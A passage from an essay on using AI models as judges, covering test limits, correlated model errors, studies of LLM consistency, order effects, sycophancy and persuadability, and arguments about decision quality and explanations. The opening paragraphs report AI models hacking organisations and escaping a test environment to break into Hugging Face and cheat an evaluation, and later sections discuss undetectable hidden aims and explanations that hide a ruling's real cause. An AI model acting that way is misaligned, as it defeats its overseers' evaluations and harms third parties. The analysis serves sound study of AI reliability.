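With 1,000 clean pairs, up to about 0.3% of cases could still contain the fault. A court that hears 100,000 cases a year could then issue as many as 300 bad rulings. With 30,000 clean pairs, the maximum falls to about ten rulings. Finding rare failures can require searches on this scale. According to KTVU, Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before determining that its Claude models had hacked three organisations.

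The calculation assumes that the system treats test files as it treats real ones. Some models seem to target the test itself. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. On either account, good scores from such a system would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it is not being scored.

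Courts can make a test look real more easily than companies that test agents can. A company that wants to see how an agent behaves in an office may have to invent the office, including its staff and emails, and the agent may be able to tell that it is fake. A court can change one detail in a recent case file and put it in the queue with the real cases, though the altered detail could still contradict something else in the file.

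A harder limit is that a test needs a standard to judge the model against. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that principles conflict, so someone has to use discretion in deciding how much each one counts. Unless people understand and structure that discretion, they cannot know what they are aligning a model to or whether they have succeeded. Comparing rulings on matched files can show that having a lawyer makes no difference, but not that the model correctly weighs a statute's wording against its purpose.

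Tests of this kind can put an upper bound on how often a suspected fault occurs, but they cannot show that a system has no wrong aim, because it may have a fault the tester did not suspect. In the essay that Johnson reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that control over a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. Developers could rule out wrong aims if they could read a model's aims directly, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

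### The same defect in every case

Replacing many judges with one model changes how errors are distributed, even if it doesn't change how many there are. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies to law the idea of algorithmic monoculture, a term economists and computer scientists use for many institutions relying on the same algorithm. It argues that this makes failures correlated even if the algorithm is more accurate than any alternative. Small errors can accumulate and create dangerous precedents, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

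An invented court shows how this works. It hears 100,000 cases a year and has 100 judges, who take 1,000 cases each. Every judge has a 1% chance of having a slant, independently of the others, and a slant corrupts 10% of the cases it touches. The court considers replacing them all with one model, which also has a 1% chance of having the slant. The expected number of corrupted cases is the same:

$$\underbrace{100\times 0.01\times 1{,}000\times 0.10}_{\text{100 judges}}=100=\underbrace{0.01\times 100{,}000\times 0.10}_{\text{one model}}$$

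The likely outcomes are very different.

| Corrupted cases in a year | Chance with 100 judges | Chance with one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0 |
| 200 | 18% | 0 |
| 300 to 9,900 | 8% | 0 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1% |

Someone who cares only about the expected number of wrong rulings should be indifferent between the model and the judges, but there are other reasons to prefer the judges. A court can reopen 100 cases, but 10,000 would overwhelm it. The model's corrupted rulings would also tend to hurt the same kind of person. If the slant favours landlords, they will learn to sue more often and tenants will learn to settle for less, so the slant would affect people who never reach court. On the other hand, the chance of no corruption is 99% with the model and 37% with the judges. The example also makes human judges look better by treating their slants as independent,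 when many judges share a background and a legal education. Nobody has measured the 1%, and if the real figure for the model were 5%, the expected number of corrupted cases would be 500.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against several objections, mainly in hiring. Critics fear that if every firm uses the same algorithm, it will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the number of people without one does too. Using a single algorithm makes a disadvantaged group more likely to lose out entirely if every available algorithm is extremely biased against that group, and less likely if none is.

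The point about fixed numbers does not apply to courts. A firm with one vacancy must reject all but one applicant, but a court has no quota of wins for tenants, so a slanted model can make every deserving tenant lose. As in hiring, though, the conclusion depends on assumptions, and the argument for excluding AI rests on a guess about how common serious slants are.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes come directly from one algorithm. In the invented court, for example, reviewers who can recognise a corrupted ruling have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one in 50 randomly chosen files from a slanted model. To check 100 judges equally well, they would need 50 files from each, or 5,000 in total. If the court finds a slant in the model, it could also run the year's files through a corrected version to see which rulings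 change. But 50 files may not be enough if each corrupted ruling is defensible on its own, as in the close deposit cases.

### Human appeals and second models

Human judges could hear appeals from the model's rulings, but how much this helps depends on who appeals. Suppose the model has the slant, all 10,000 corrupted rulings go against tenants, and tenants appeal 2% of their losses and win 30% of their appeals, as in the earlier deposit example. They would bring 200 appeals and win 60, leaving 9,940 corrupted rulings in place. Appeals would be just as ineffective against one slanted human judge, whose 100 corrupted rulings would produce two appeals. But somebody could notice a pattern in 200 appeals against one system, provided that the court collects them in one place.

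The court could instead compare different models and send a case to a judge whenever they disagree. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models often give conflicting predictions about the same person, so a comparison would flag some cases, but it would miss cases where the models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly choose the same wrong answer. In a dataset of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger dataset of 349 models, whose questions usually had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they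 came from different companies and had different designs, so a court that buys the two best systems on the market may find that they often make the same mistakes.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such figures. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and random choice is only one possible baseline. A difficult question may have one tempting wrong answer that careful people would also choose. In addition, Kim and colleagues used general exam questions rather than lawsuits, and the models they tested are at least a year and a half old.

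For a court, the baseline matters less than how often both models are wrong at once. In a dispute with only two possible results, models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing them can never reveal the error. Suppose each model is wrong in 10% of 100,000 cases. If the errors are independent, the models disagree in 18,000 cases, which go to a judge, and share an undetected error in 1,000. If half of each model's errors are shared, they disagree in only 10,000 cases and share an undetected error in 5,000. The second scenario would look better to an administrator, because the models agree more often and judges have fewer cases to decide. The figures from Kim and colleagues cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they cannot show which scenario is more realistic.

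Using another model as the appeal court would have a related problem. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked mistakes they shared as correct. The effect was larger for models from the same company. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for human review, and is most useful for finding cases that a person should read.

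### When a possible defect is reason enough to withhold power

The premises so far establish only that an AI system may have a defect that tests and appeals might miss. The final premise is that this possibility justifies a prohibition. Winter comes close to this when he says that advanced artificial judges may pose a great risk to judicial independence, which society arguably should not take until the necessary safety mechanisms exist. However, he is concerned about power shifting from courts to legislatures rather than about AI having hidden aims, and he asks for delay rather than a permanent ban. On discrimination he takes nearly the opposite view, saying that AI only has to do better than human judges and that we may even be obligated to adopt it if it does.

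Read strictly, the premise also excludes human judges. No examination can rule out that a judge has a lasting bias against tenants, and the judge may not know about it. Caputo, who treats constraining judges and aligning models as versions of one problem, adds that the constraints legal theory places on human judges seem to be breaking down. A principle that would disqualify every human judge cannot be right as it stands, so its defenders have to explain what makes a model different.

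One answer is that a slanted model does more damage, corrupting 10,000 cases a year in the example while a slanted judge corrupts 100. But this reasoning would allow a model that decides only 1,000 cases a year. It would also count against a human supreme court, whose mistaken reading of a statute binds every judge below it. People accept that risk partly because a supreme court has several members, hears both sides and publishes its reasons, and because the legislature can change the statute. A court could apply similar protections to a model, although published reasons would protect less if they didn't match what drove the ruling.

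A better answer is that courts have centuries of experience with human judges. Their rules reflect what they have learned about how judges can be biased, which is why a judge may not hear a cousin's case, for example. Nobody has a comparable list of biases for LLMs, and a vendor's update may make one obsolete. This justifies more caution about models than about people even if both are equally likely to be slanted, because the estimate for people rests on far more evidence. The caution is temporary, since experience with models will accumulate.

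In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) would drop the strict standard and ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. OpenAI seems to have applied a standard of this kind to GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A later model could meet that bar without anyone proving that it has no defects. Public law is similar. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains that American administrative law presumes that Congress can authorise agencies to make rules and decide cases in pursuit of specified objectives. The law doesn't first require proof that every official has the right aims.

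LaCroix's question of "for whom" a system is aligned matters in the invented court. If a system is right in 99% of cases but its errors fall mainly on tenants without lawyers, it may be aligned enough for the ministry that pays for it but not for those tenants, who are the least able to complain.

The premise is much more plausible if weakened to the claim that no decision-maker should exercise coercive power across a whole court when a defect could go undetected and its effects would be hard to reverse. This version doesn't exclude ordinary human judges. It also means a court could weaken the case for excluding an AI model by testing it better, having people regularly review its decisions, or giving it fewer cases.

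### Which uses the argument rules out

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't justify banning all use of AI by judges, because the premises concern the power to decide cases. Curl and colleagues are among the sharpest critics of AI in legal interpretation, yet they expect LLMs to help judges find historical materials and draft documents. They object to treating a model as an authority on what words mean. Extending the argument to research would require showing that judges accept an AI tool's output without checking it.

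A ban on final decisions is more common. *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) accepts that AI may offer recommendations if human judges keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. But such a ban achieves too little if "final" only means that a decision cannot be appealed. It would still allow a model to issue rulings that took effect unless somebody appealed, and in the invented court 9,940 of the 10,000 corrupted rulings would still stand.

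The argument justifies only a ban on unreviewed AI decisions where the ruling is coercive and hard to undo. Before an eviction or a detention takes effect, a human judge should consider the case on its merits rather than just sign the system's draft. The judge has to read the file as well as the system's reasons, because the evidence about misleading explanations gives grounds to distrust those reasons.

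The argument is much weaker for small debts if the losing side can get a full hearing from a judge just by objecting, as debtors can under Estonia's order for payment. An objection costs less than an appeal, and the court can return the money. Some people will still fail to object to claims they could have defeated, so a court that automates such orders should have judges review a random sample of the uncontested ones. The argument is weaker still when two companies agree to let an AI system settle a dispute over a late delivery, since both chose the system and can choose another for the next contract. A tenant whose landlord put the same clause in a standard lease had no such choice.

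## How predictably AI models decide cases in tests

Predictability is central to Kieffaber's case for machine judges, but it can mean several things. It can mean that an AI judge deciding a tenant's case would reach the same result if the court ran the same file again. It can also mean that the result would stay the same if someone reordered the papers or changed a detail with no legal bearing, such as how likeable the tenant seems, if the landlord hired a better lawyer, or if the court ran the case six months later, after the vendor had updated the model. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and most experiments cover only one or two of them.

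### Asking the same question twice

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 hard questions about which party should win, drawn from real cases and including the facts and both sides' arguments. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times with identical wording. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero, making the output as predictable as the setting allows. All three models still sometimes gave different answers to the same question. One likely reason is that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest, and a single different token can change the rest of the answer. A court therefore could not fully prevent inconsistent answers by setting the temperature to zero.

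Newer models have replaced all three. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested later models on 15 appeals that had divided the judges. They used 20 set-ups, some of which were the same model with more or less room to reason. When a model saw only the facts and the legal question, it named its usual winner between 71% and 97% of the time. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) all reached at least 89%.

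Even if a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, two tenants with identical cases will get different results 18% of the time ($2\times0.9\times0.1$). The court could run the model five times on each case and use the majority answer, which would match the usual answer about 99% of the time if the runs were independent. But this helps least in the closest cases. If the model favours the tenant in only 55% of runs, the majority will favour the tenant 59% of the time, which is still close to chance.

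### Sympathy and precedent in a war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiments on AI judges test whether legally irrelevant facts influence them. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran ran two, each using a problem that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. Their results can therefore be compared with the decisions of human judges, while most tests of AI lack a human comparison.

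In the first experiment in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. This 2 × 2 design produced four versions of the appeal, and comparing the decisions across them separates the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent.

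Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave each human judge 55 minutes with the case. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would have more influence than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics. This supports Winter's point that a judge's explanation need not reveal the thinking behind the decision.

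Spamann and Klöhn's sample was small. They put its size at 32 judges in 2016 and at 31 in later work, so only about eight judges saw each version of the case. But a larger study, *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, and precedent again had a barely detectable effect. The researchers estimated that this effect was smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

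GPT-4o did the opposite, responding strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) had found the same pattern in 91 students at elite American law schools. Posner and Saran tried without success to write prompts that would make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They conclude that it is a formalist judge, one who decides by the stated legal rule and disregards considerations such as sympathy for a party.

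A court would want a model to ignore sympathy based on irrelevant facts. The response to precedent is harder to assess because Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak. A good lawyer might have given it little weight, so a model that responds to it strongly could be overrating it. The prompts failed to change the model's approach. That makes the model predictable, but it also means a court could not get a different approach by asking for one. Newer models may be easier to steer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

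### A car accident between two states

The second experiment used a problem with a more definite answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which affected how much the injured person could recover because only one state capped damages.

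The test used eight versions of the case, which varied in three ways. The first was the state where the judge sat. A judge in Wyoming had to apply a rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, while a judge in South Dakota had to apply a standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The second was which of two states the accident happened in. Both people involved lived in the other state, so the rule and the standard could lead to different answers. The third was which party the case papers made more sympathetic.

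Posner and Saran gave this problem to OpenAI's GPT-5 and published the results in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the judges more favorably, as inconsistent but only occasionally wrong.

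The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, a definition they took from Klerman and Spamann. A decision is therefore "correct" if it reaches the result that the doctrine of the judge's own state indicates on its face. Posner and Saran acknowledge that this can be unfair to judges who applied the standard, since they may have deliberately used the discretion it allows.

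The 52% figure also probably overstates how confused the judges were. The problem has two possible answers, and if the researchers spread the versions evenly, each answer was correct for about half the judges, so a group that always awarded full damages would score about 50%. In a 2021 draft of their study, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges did award full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a 2023 summary, they also described some bias towards plaintiffs, and a tendency among judges who should have applied the standard to follow the old place-of-accident rule. These judges may have shared a view of what an injured person deserves, or a habit from law school. A lawyer who knew about that view or habit could predict their decisions fairly well, but not by reading the law.

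Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges this time, so federal judges seem to respond to a likeable party in some cases but not others. Any claim that AI is less swayed by sympathy than people should therefore be limited to a specific kind of case.

GPT-5's perfect record is good evidence that it can apply this doctrine and ignore an irrelevant appeal to sympathy. It is much weaker evidence about other cases, because every run was a version of one dispute. The calculation in which 1,000 clean tests limit the fault rate to about 0.3% assumes randomly chosen cases, so it doesn't apply to 1,000 runs of the same accident, which would mostly show how consistently the model decides that one case. Klerman and Spamann also published their study before GPT-5 came out, so the model may have been trained on discussions of it.

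Models do not get perfect scores on broader tests. Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard* ranks models on a wide collection of legal reasoning tasks. The top model, Claude Fable 5, is much newer than GPT-5 and still scores 88.56%, although some of its misses may come from questionable answer keys. The car accident problem also left out much of what makes trials difficult, because the judges and the model read settled facts and did not have to decide which witnesses to believe.

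### Putting the other side first

The order in which a judge reads two sets of arguments has no legal significance, so changing it should not change the result. Suttle and Lillis tested this as part of a larger experiment. They had four models write arguments for both sides of each of the 15 appeals. Their 20 judge set-ups then read the facts with one argument for each side and named a winner. In a follow-up, they took the trials in which GPT-5.1 had argued against GPT-4o and swapped the order of the parties.

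The swap changed the winner in anywhere from 11% of trials, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 58%, with GPT-5-nano, a small model with almost no reasoning enabled. Random decisions would change 50% of the time, so GPT-5-nano's decisions in these trials were no more consistent than chance. In eight of the 20 set-ups, decisions also leaned consistently towards the party in one position, either first or second.

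Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer to the same file. Suttle and Lillis argue that in almost all cases the order mattered substantially more than this variation. Their figures support the claim better for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its higher reasoning setting, named its usual winner 97% of the time when given no arguments. Two runs at that rate would disagree at most about 6% of the time, but swapping the order changed 18% of its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named its usual winner 92% of the time, so two runs on the same file could disagree up to 15% of the time. Ordinary variation may therefore explain all of the 11% of its results that changed when the order was swapped.

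Wills, who studies order effects in language models, cites research in which the order of the evidence in criminal cases also influenced legal professionals, including judges. But a court can easily run a model on both orders and send the case to a judge if the results conflict.

A model's earlier answer can also affect its next decision. Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it one argument for the other side. In one version, the model saw only the facts and this argument. In another, it also saw its first answer, as it would in a continuing chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision 11% of the time in the first version and 55% in the second. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's learned tendency to agree with its user. GPT-5.1, in its lower reasoning setting, changed its decision less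 often when it saw its earlier answer (6% of the time) than when it didn't (19%).

If a judge tests a tentative view by arguing with a chatbot and the chatbot gives way, the judge may take this as a sign that the objection was good, even though the same objection in a new chat would have produced a different response. Suttle and Lillis found that this problem largely disappeared when the model read arguments from two opposing sides, because there was no single user to agree with.

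### How much a better advocate gains

A judge should be open to persuasion, since it is unfair to decide a case before hearing both sides. But a judge who simply sides with the more skilful advocate is not deciding on the merits. Suttle and Lillis designed their main experiment to measure where models fall between these two extremes.

They chose appeals with at least one dissenting judge, on the assumption that experts can reasonably disagree about the answer. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales and five from Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the advocates, and chance decided which of them argued for which side. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half for each pair:

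$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the number of wins for each advocate, and $n$ is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, $p_2$ is 0.25, the difference between 75% and an even split.

In about 24,000 decisions, every judge model favoured the stronger advocate, who won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90% across all models and 66% to 79% for the large commercial ones.

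If the same held for close deposit disputes, and the landlord had the strongest of these advocates and the tenant the weakest, the tenant would win between 21% and 34% of cases that should split evenly. But a good lawyer presumably sways human judges too, and Suttle and Lillis did not give them the same arguments, so their figures cannot show whether models are more easily swayed than human judges. These advocates were also all AI models, so a tenant without a lawyer might close much of the gap by switching to a better chatbot.

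A low score on this measure is not always a good sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score of any judge, but it changed its answer about 80% of the time when it read only one side's argument. It seems to have been unable to tell strong arguments from weak ones, so opposing arguments cancelled out and the result was close to random. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also had fairly low scores. In the one-sided trials, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers less than 20% of the time. This suggests that they were relying on their own analysis.

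It would be less worrying if models favoured advocates who made better legal points. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. An advocate with the summary won more often than the same model without it in all eight match-ups, so legal content does have some effect on the outcome. The effect was small, though, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. In that one, GPT-4o with the summary won 68% of the time against GPT-4o with only the facts.

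They also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and pick the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The judge models may be responding to something in the writing that lawyers don't value. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little better than chance, so their ratings are a weak standard for evaluating the models.

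Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This fits Posner and Saran's description of a formalist, and it could matter in a case like the late deposit, where the text favours the tenant and the purpose arguably favours the landlord. Suttle and Lillis warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because an advocate may turn to purpose only when the text is against them.

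### When the vendor changes the model

Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, raises the problem of model drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time. A court that tested a system in January may be using something different in June under the same product name.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their follow-up on the order of arguments, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeat the original trials with it for a fair comparison. A court that had already decided 10,000 deposit disputes with the old model could not easily decide them again.

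Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much an update has changed. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.03% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.40%. The newer model might have corrected a few mistakes and changed nothing else, or corrected all the old mistakes and made new ones on other questions. Based on the scores alone, the proportion of questions that only one model gets right could be anywhere from 0.4% to 26%. A vendor could truthfully call the update a slight improvement even if one tenant in four got a different result.

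A court can avoid unannounced updates by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal numbers so that anyone can keep and run a fixed copy. Suttle and Lillis expect many users of legal tools to prefer such models, partly for security. The drawback in their tests was that the advocate's strength affected results more with large open models, where the strongest advocate got between 75% and just over 90% of wins against the weakest, compared with 66% to 79% with large closed ones. Newer open models may have narrowed the gap. A fixed copy also can't take account of next year's statute unless the court supplies the statute with the file, and the court would give up improvements along with unwanted changes.

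### Steady answers to questions without an agreed one

A system that always favours landlords in close cases would be misaligned, but it would do very well in all of these tests. Its decisions would not change with the order of the papers or the quality of the lawyers, and a court could freeze the system to prevent updates from changing them.

Testing what a system aims at requires a standard for right answers, and the experiments are weak on this point. In 2024, Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 cases the Court had decided that term. Claude reached the Court's result in 27, or 73%. But the Court reverses the lower court in roughly two-thirds of the cases it hears, so a program that always answered "reverse" might have scored nearly as well. In the ten cases where Claude and the Court differed, Unikowsky often found Claude's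 analysis more persuasive. The 73% figure measures how well Claude predicted the Court's decisions, so it cannot settle which of them was right about the law.

The contrast between questions with and without an agreed answer is clearest in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025). The paper tested several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice paper, but none passed the part that requires a written judgment. When models graded the answers, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. The models tested are now out of date, and current ones might well pass, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high score on multiple-choice questions as evidence that a model can write a judgment.

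Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models with ordinary people on questions that have no single correct answer. Law often requires people to behave "reasonably" without giving a number. Patel and colleagues wrote or borrowed 25 questions about such standards, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. They asked about half of 500 online participants for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They then asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) had earlier provided some evidence that models reflect concepts people use in such judgments.

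The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less. Sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, giving much the same number every time where people gave a range. This makes the answers repeatable, but it may also make them less reasonable, since the law uses a standard so that the answer can depend on the circumstances. However, the questions contained no detailed facts for the models to consider, and the models had to give a number without any reasoning. They might be more flexible with a full case file.

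Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to favour companies and the government more than people's answers did, and that they were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers present these findings as preliminary. If they hold up, averaging 20 runs of a model would not remove the lean, because most of the answers would share it.

Whether the lean is an error depends on what "reasonable" means. If reasonable notice means what most people consider fair, a model that gives landlords more latitude than the public does is wrong about the law. But Patel and colleagues point out that reasonableness also concerns what people ought to do, which may differ from what they usually do or expect. On that reading, a survey of 500 people cannot provide the right answer for the landlord, and a difference between the models and the public does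 not by itself show which is mistaken.

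## Whether a better decision would be enough

Suppose better tests settle these doubts and show that an AI system decides deposit disputes at least as well as the judges it would replace. The risk of bad decisions would then no longer be a reason to oppose the system. Anyone who still objected would have to say what courts owe litigants besides good decisions.

### What courts owe litigants

The American law professors Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese argue that litigants have a claim to a better decision rather than to a human one. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument and sets it out before criticising it. The argument starts from the fact that people already make many of the choices behind an automated decision, such as what data the system learns from and what it should aim at. Someone who demands a human decision is therefore asking for human judgement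 at a particular moment, once the system is handling their case. But a human may not help much then, because human judges are also biased and inconsistent, they can treat a litigant as a number, and nobody can observe their reasoning. If the complaint is about bias or disrespect, the court should use whichever decision-maker shows less of it, which depends on the technology.

Cox mentions Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance in the United States because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her file. Nobody discovered the mistake until a conscientious person checked. This seems to show why people need a human to appeal to. Huq argues that human review in such cases brings a short-term gain, while correcting the system helps everyone it would otherwise get wrong. That is a good answer once somebody knows about the fault, but in Taylor's case it took human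 review to discover it.

Huq did not extend the argument to judging. In 2020, he made an exception for decisions that involve ethical judgement, and he thought automated judges were fanciful. Cox points out that this exception rested partly on what machines could not do at the time. LLMs can now write plausible opinions, so the exception may not last.

Eugene Volokh, another American law professor, has proposed judging AI opinions by how well they persuade, and comparing the machine with the average person it would replace rather than the best judge imaginable. The comparison is fair, since most tenants get an average judge. Persuasion is a weaker test, because a skilled writer can produce a persuasive opinion for either side of a close case. A system that always favoured landlords in close cases could therefore pass every time.

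Cox asks whether a machine has to be better on average, consistently, or in the cases that matter most. Suppose a court hears 9,900 deposit disputes and 100 evictions a year, and its judges get 5% of each wrong. An AI system gets 2% of the deposit disputes and 20% of the evictions wrong. It is much better on average, with 218 mistakes to the judges' 500. But it wrongly evicts 20 families, while the judges would wrongly evict 5.

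### A machine that applies every statute predictably

Kieffaber avoids these difficulties by imagining an AI judge that works well. His thought experiment is set in 2030, in a new democratic republic where human legislators write the statutes and a state-run LLM called Judge.AI replaces human judges in applying them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether something they plan to do is legal, and the answer binds Judge.AI if the matter later comes to court. The country has no case law and needs no lawyers. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who believe judges should apply the words of a statute as written, have to call this a utopia.

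He reaches this conclusion by arguing that predictability is the only goal of textualism. Textualists also appeal to legitimacy and democracy, but he thinks both come down to predictability. We want laws to seem legitimate so that people will follow them, and we want people to follow them because lawlessness is unpredictable. States and warlords both kill people, but citizens can know in advance when a state will. A majority can vote for anything, including the end of its own freedom, so he thinks democracy is valuable because it lets people know the rules, not because it produces good laws.

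Judge.AI would have advantages. For example, the landlord whose deadline falls on a public holiday could ask on day 29 whether he may pay on day 31. At present, he might find out only after a lawsuit.

However, a machine can be predictable and still get the law wrong. Suppose the statute allows 30 days and Judge.AI always allows 31. Every landlord can look this up and rely on it, but a textualist would surely object, because the legislature wrote 30. Textualists must therefore care about fidelity to the text as well as predictability. Kieffaber could reply that by "predictable" he means that people can deduce the result from the rule. He denies, for example, that a despot who always rules in his own interest is predictable, because the despot could change his mind. In that sense, a machine that allows 31 days is not predictable either. But then Judge.AI is predictable only if its answers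 follow from the statute, and being able to ask it in advance does not show that they do, because citizens could ask the faulty machine too.

Kieffaber assumes that Judge.AI is aligned by stipulating that it is perfectly neutral and interprets words with perfect accuracy. That assumption is legitimate in a thought experiment about what textualists should want, but it gives a court no reason to trust an actual system.

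Judge.AI's advance answers also depend on the facts the citizen types in. A landlord who writes that the tenant stained the carpet will learn the legal outcome if that is true. If the tenant says the stain was already there, someone still has to decide whom to believe.

### Reasons that match the decision

A litigant who accepts that a system usually decides well may still want to know why it ruled as it did. Cox distinguishes between wanting a description of what actually produced the decision and wanting a justification, meaning reasons to accept it. An aligned explanation gives both, because the considerations that justify the decision are the ones that produced it.

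Suppose a system tells a tenant that she lost because the stain went beyond ordinary wear, when it actually ruled against her because she had no lawyer. The stated reason might be good law, but it gives her bad guidance for her next tenancy. It also hides her best ground for an appeal and the fact that a tenant with a lawyer and the same stain would have won.

Cox reviews two reasons for thinking that machines cannot give aligned explanations. A model may combine so many interdependent factors that nobody can follow them. Or people may be able to identify a factor but not see why it should matter, for example if a system ruled more often for tenants whose letters contain short paragraphs. Developers can instead explain a simpler model that approximates the original, but one that matched the original exactly would be just as hard to understand. Cox does not claim that these limits are permanent.

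Posner raised a related doubt about LLMs in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments but that it is unclear whether these arguments motivated the decisions. He also described a "paradox of the official story", the gap between how judges justify decisions in public and how they make them. LLMs learn law mostly from the official story, because that is what published opinions contain. A model can therefore learn to write like a judge without learning how judges actually decide, and its own decision may have yet another cause.

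Posner's paradox counts against human judges as well. Cox argues that good judges have this problem too, not only bad judges who hide a prejudice or a political preference behind legal reasons.

### Why a conscientious judge may leave out the real reason

Cox's argument concerns judges who know the facts but face normative uncertainty about how to rule. She illustrates it with an invented case, *Primo v. Turner*. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control towards a crowded intersection. The only thing she can make the car do is turn right, where a cyclist called Primo is riding. She does so, and the car hits Primo, who sues.

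The judge thinks two theories are each 50% likely to be correct. On the first, public necessity is a complete defence, so Turner should win. On the second, the defence does not cover people who use someone as a mere means of saving others, so Primo should win. Each theory also implies that the answer is obvious and that the opposite ruling would be a serious mistake.

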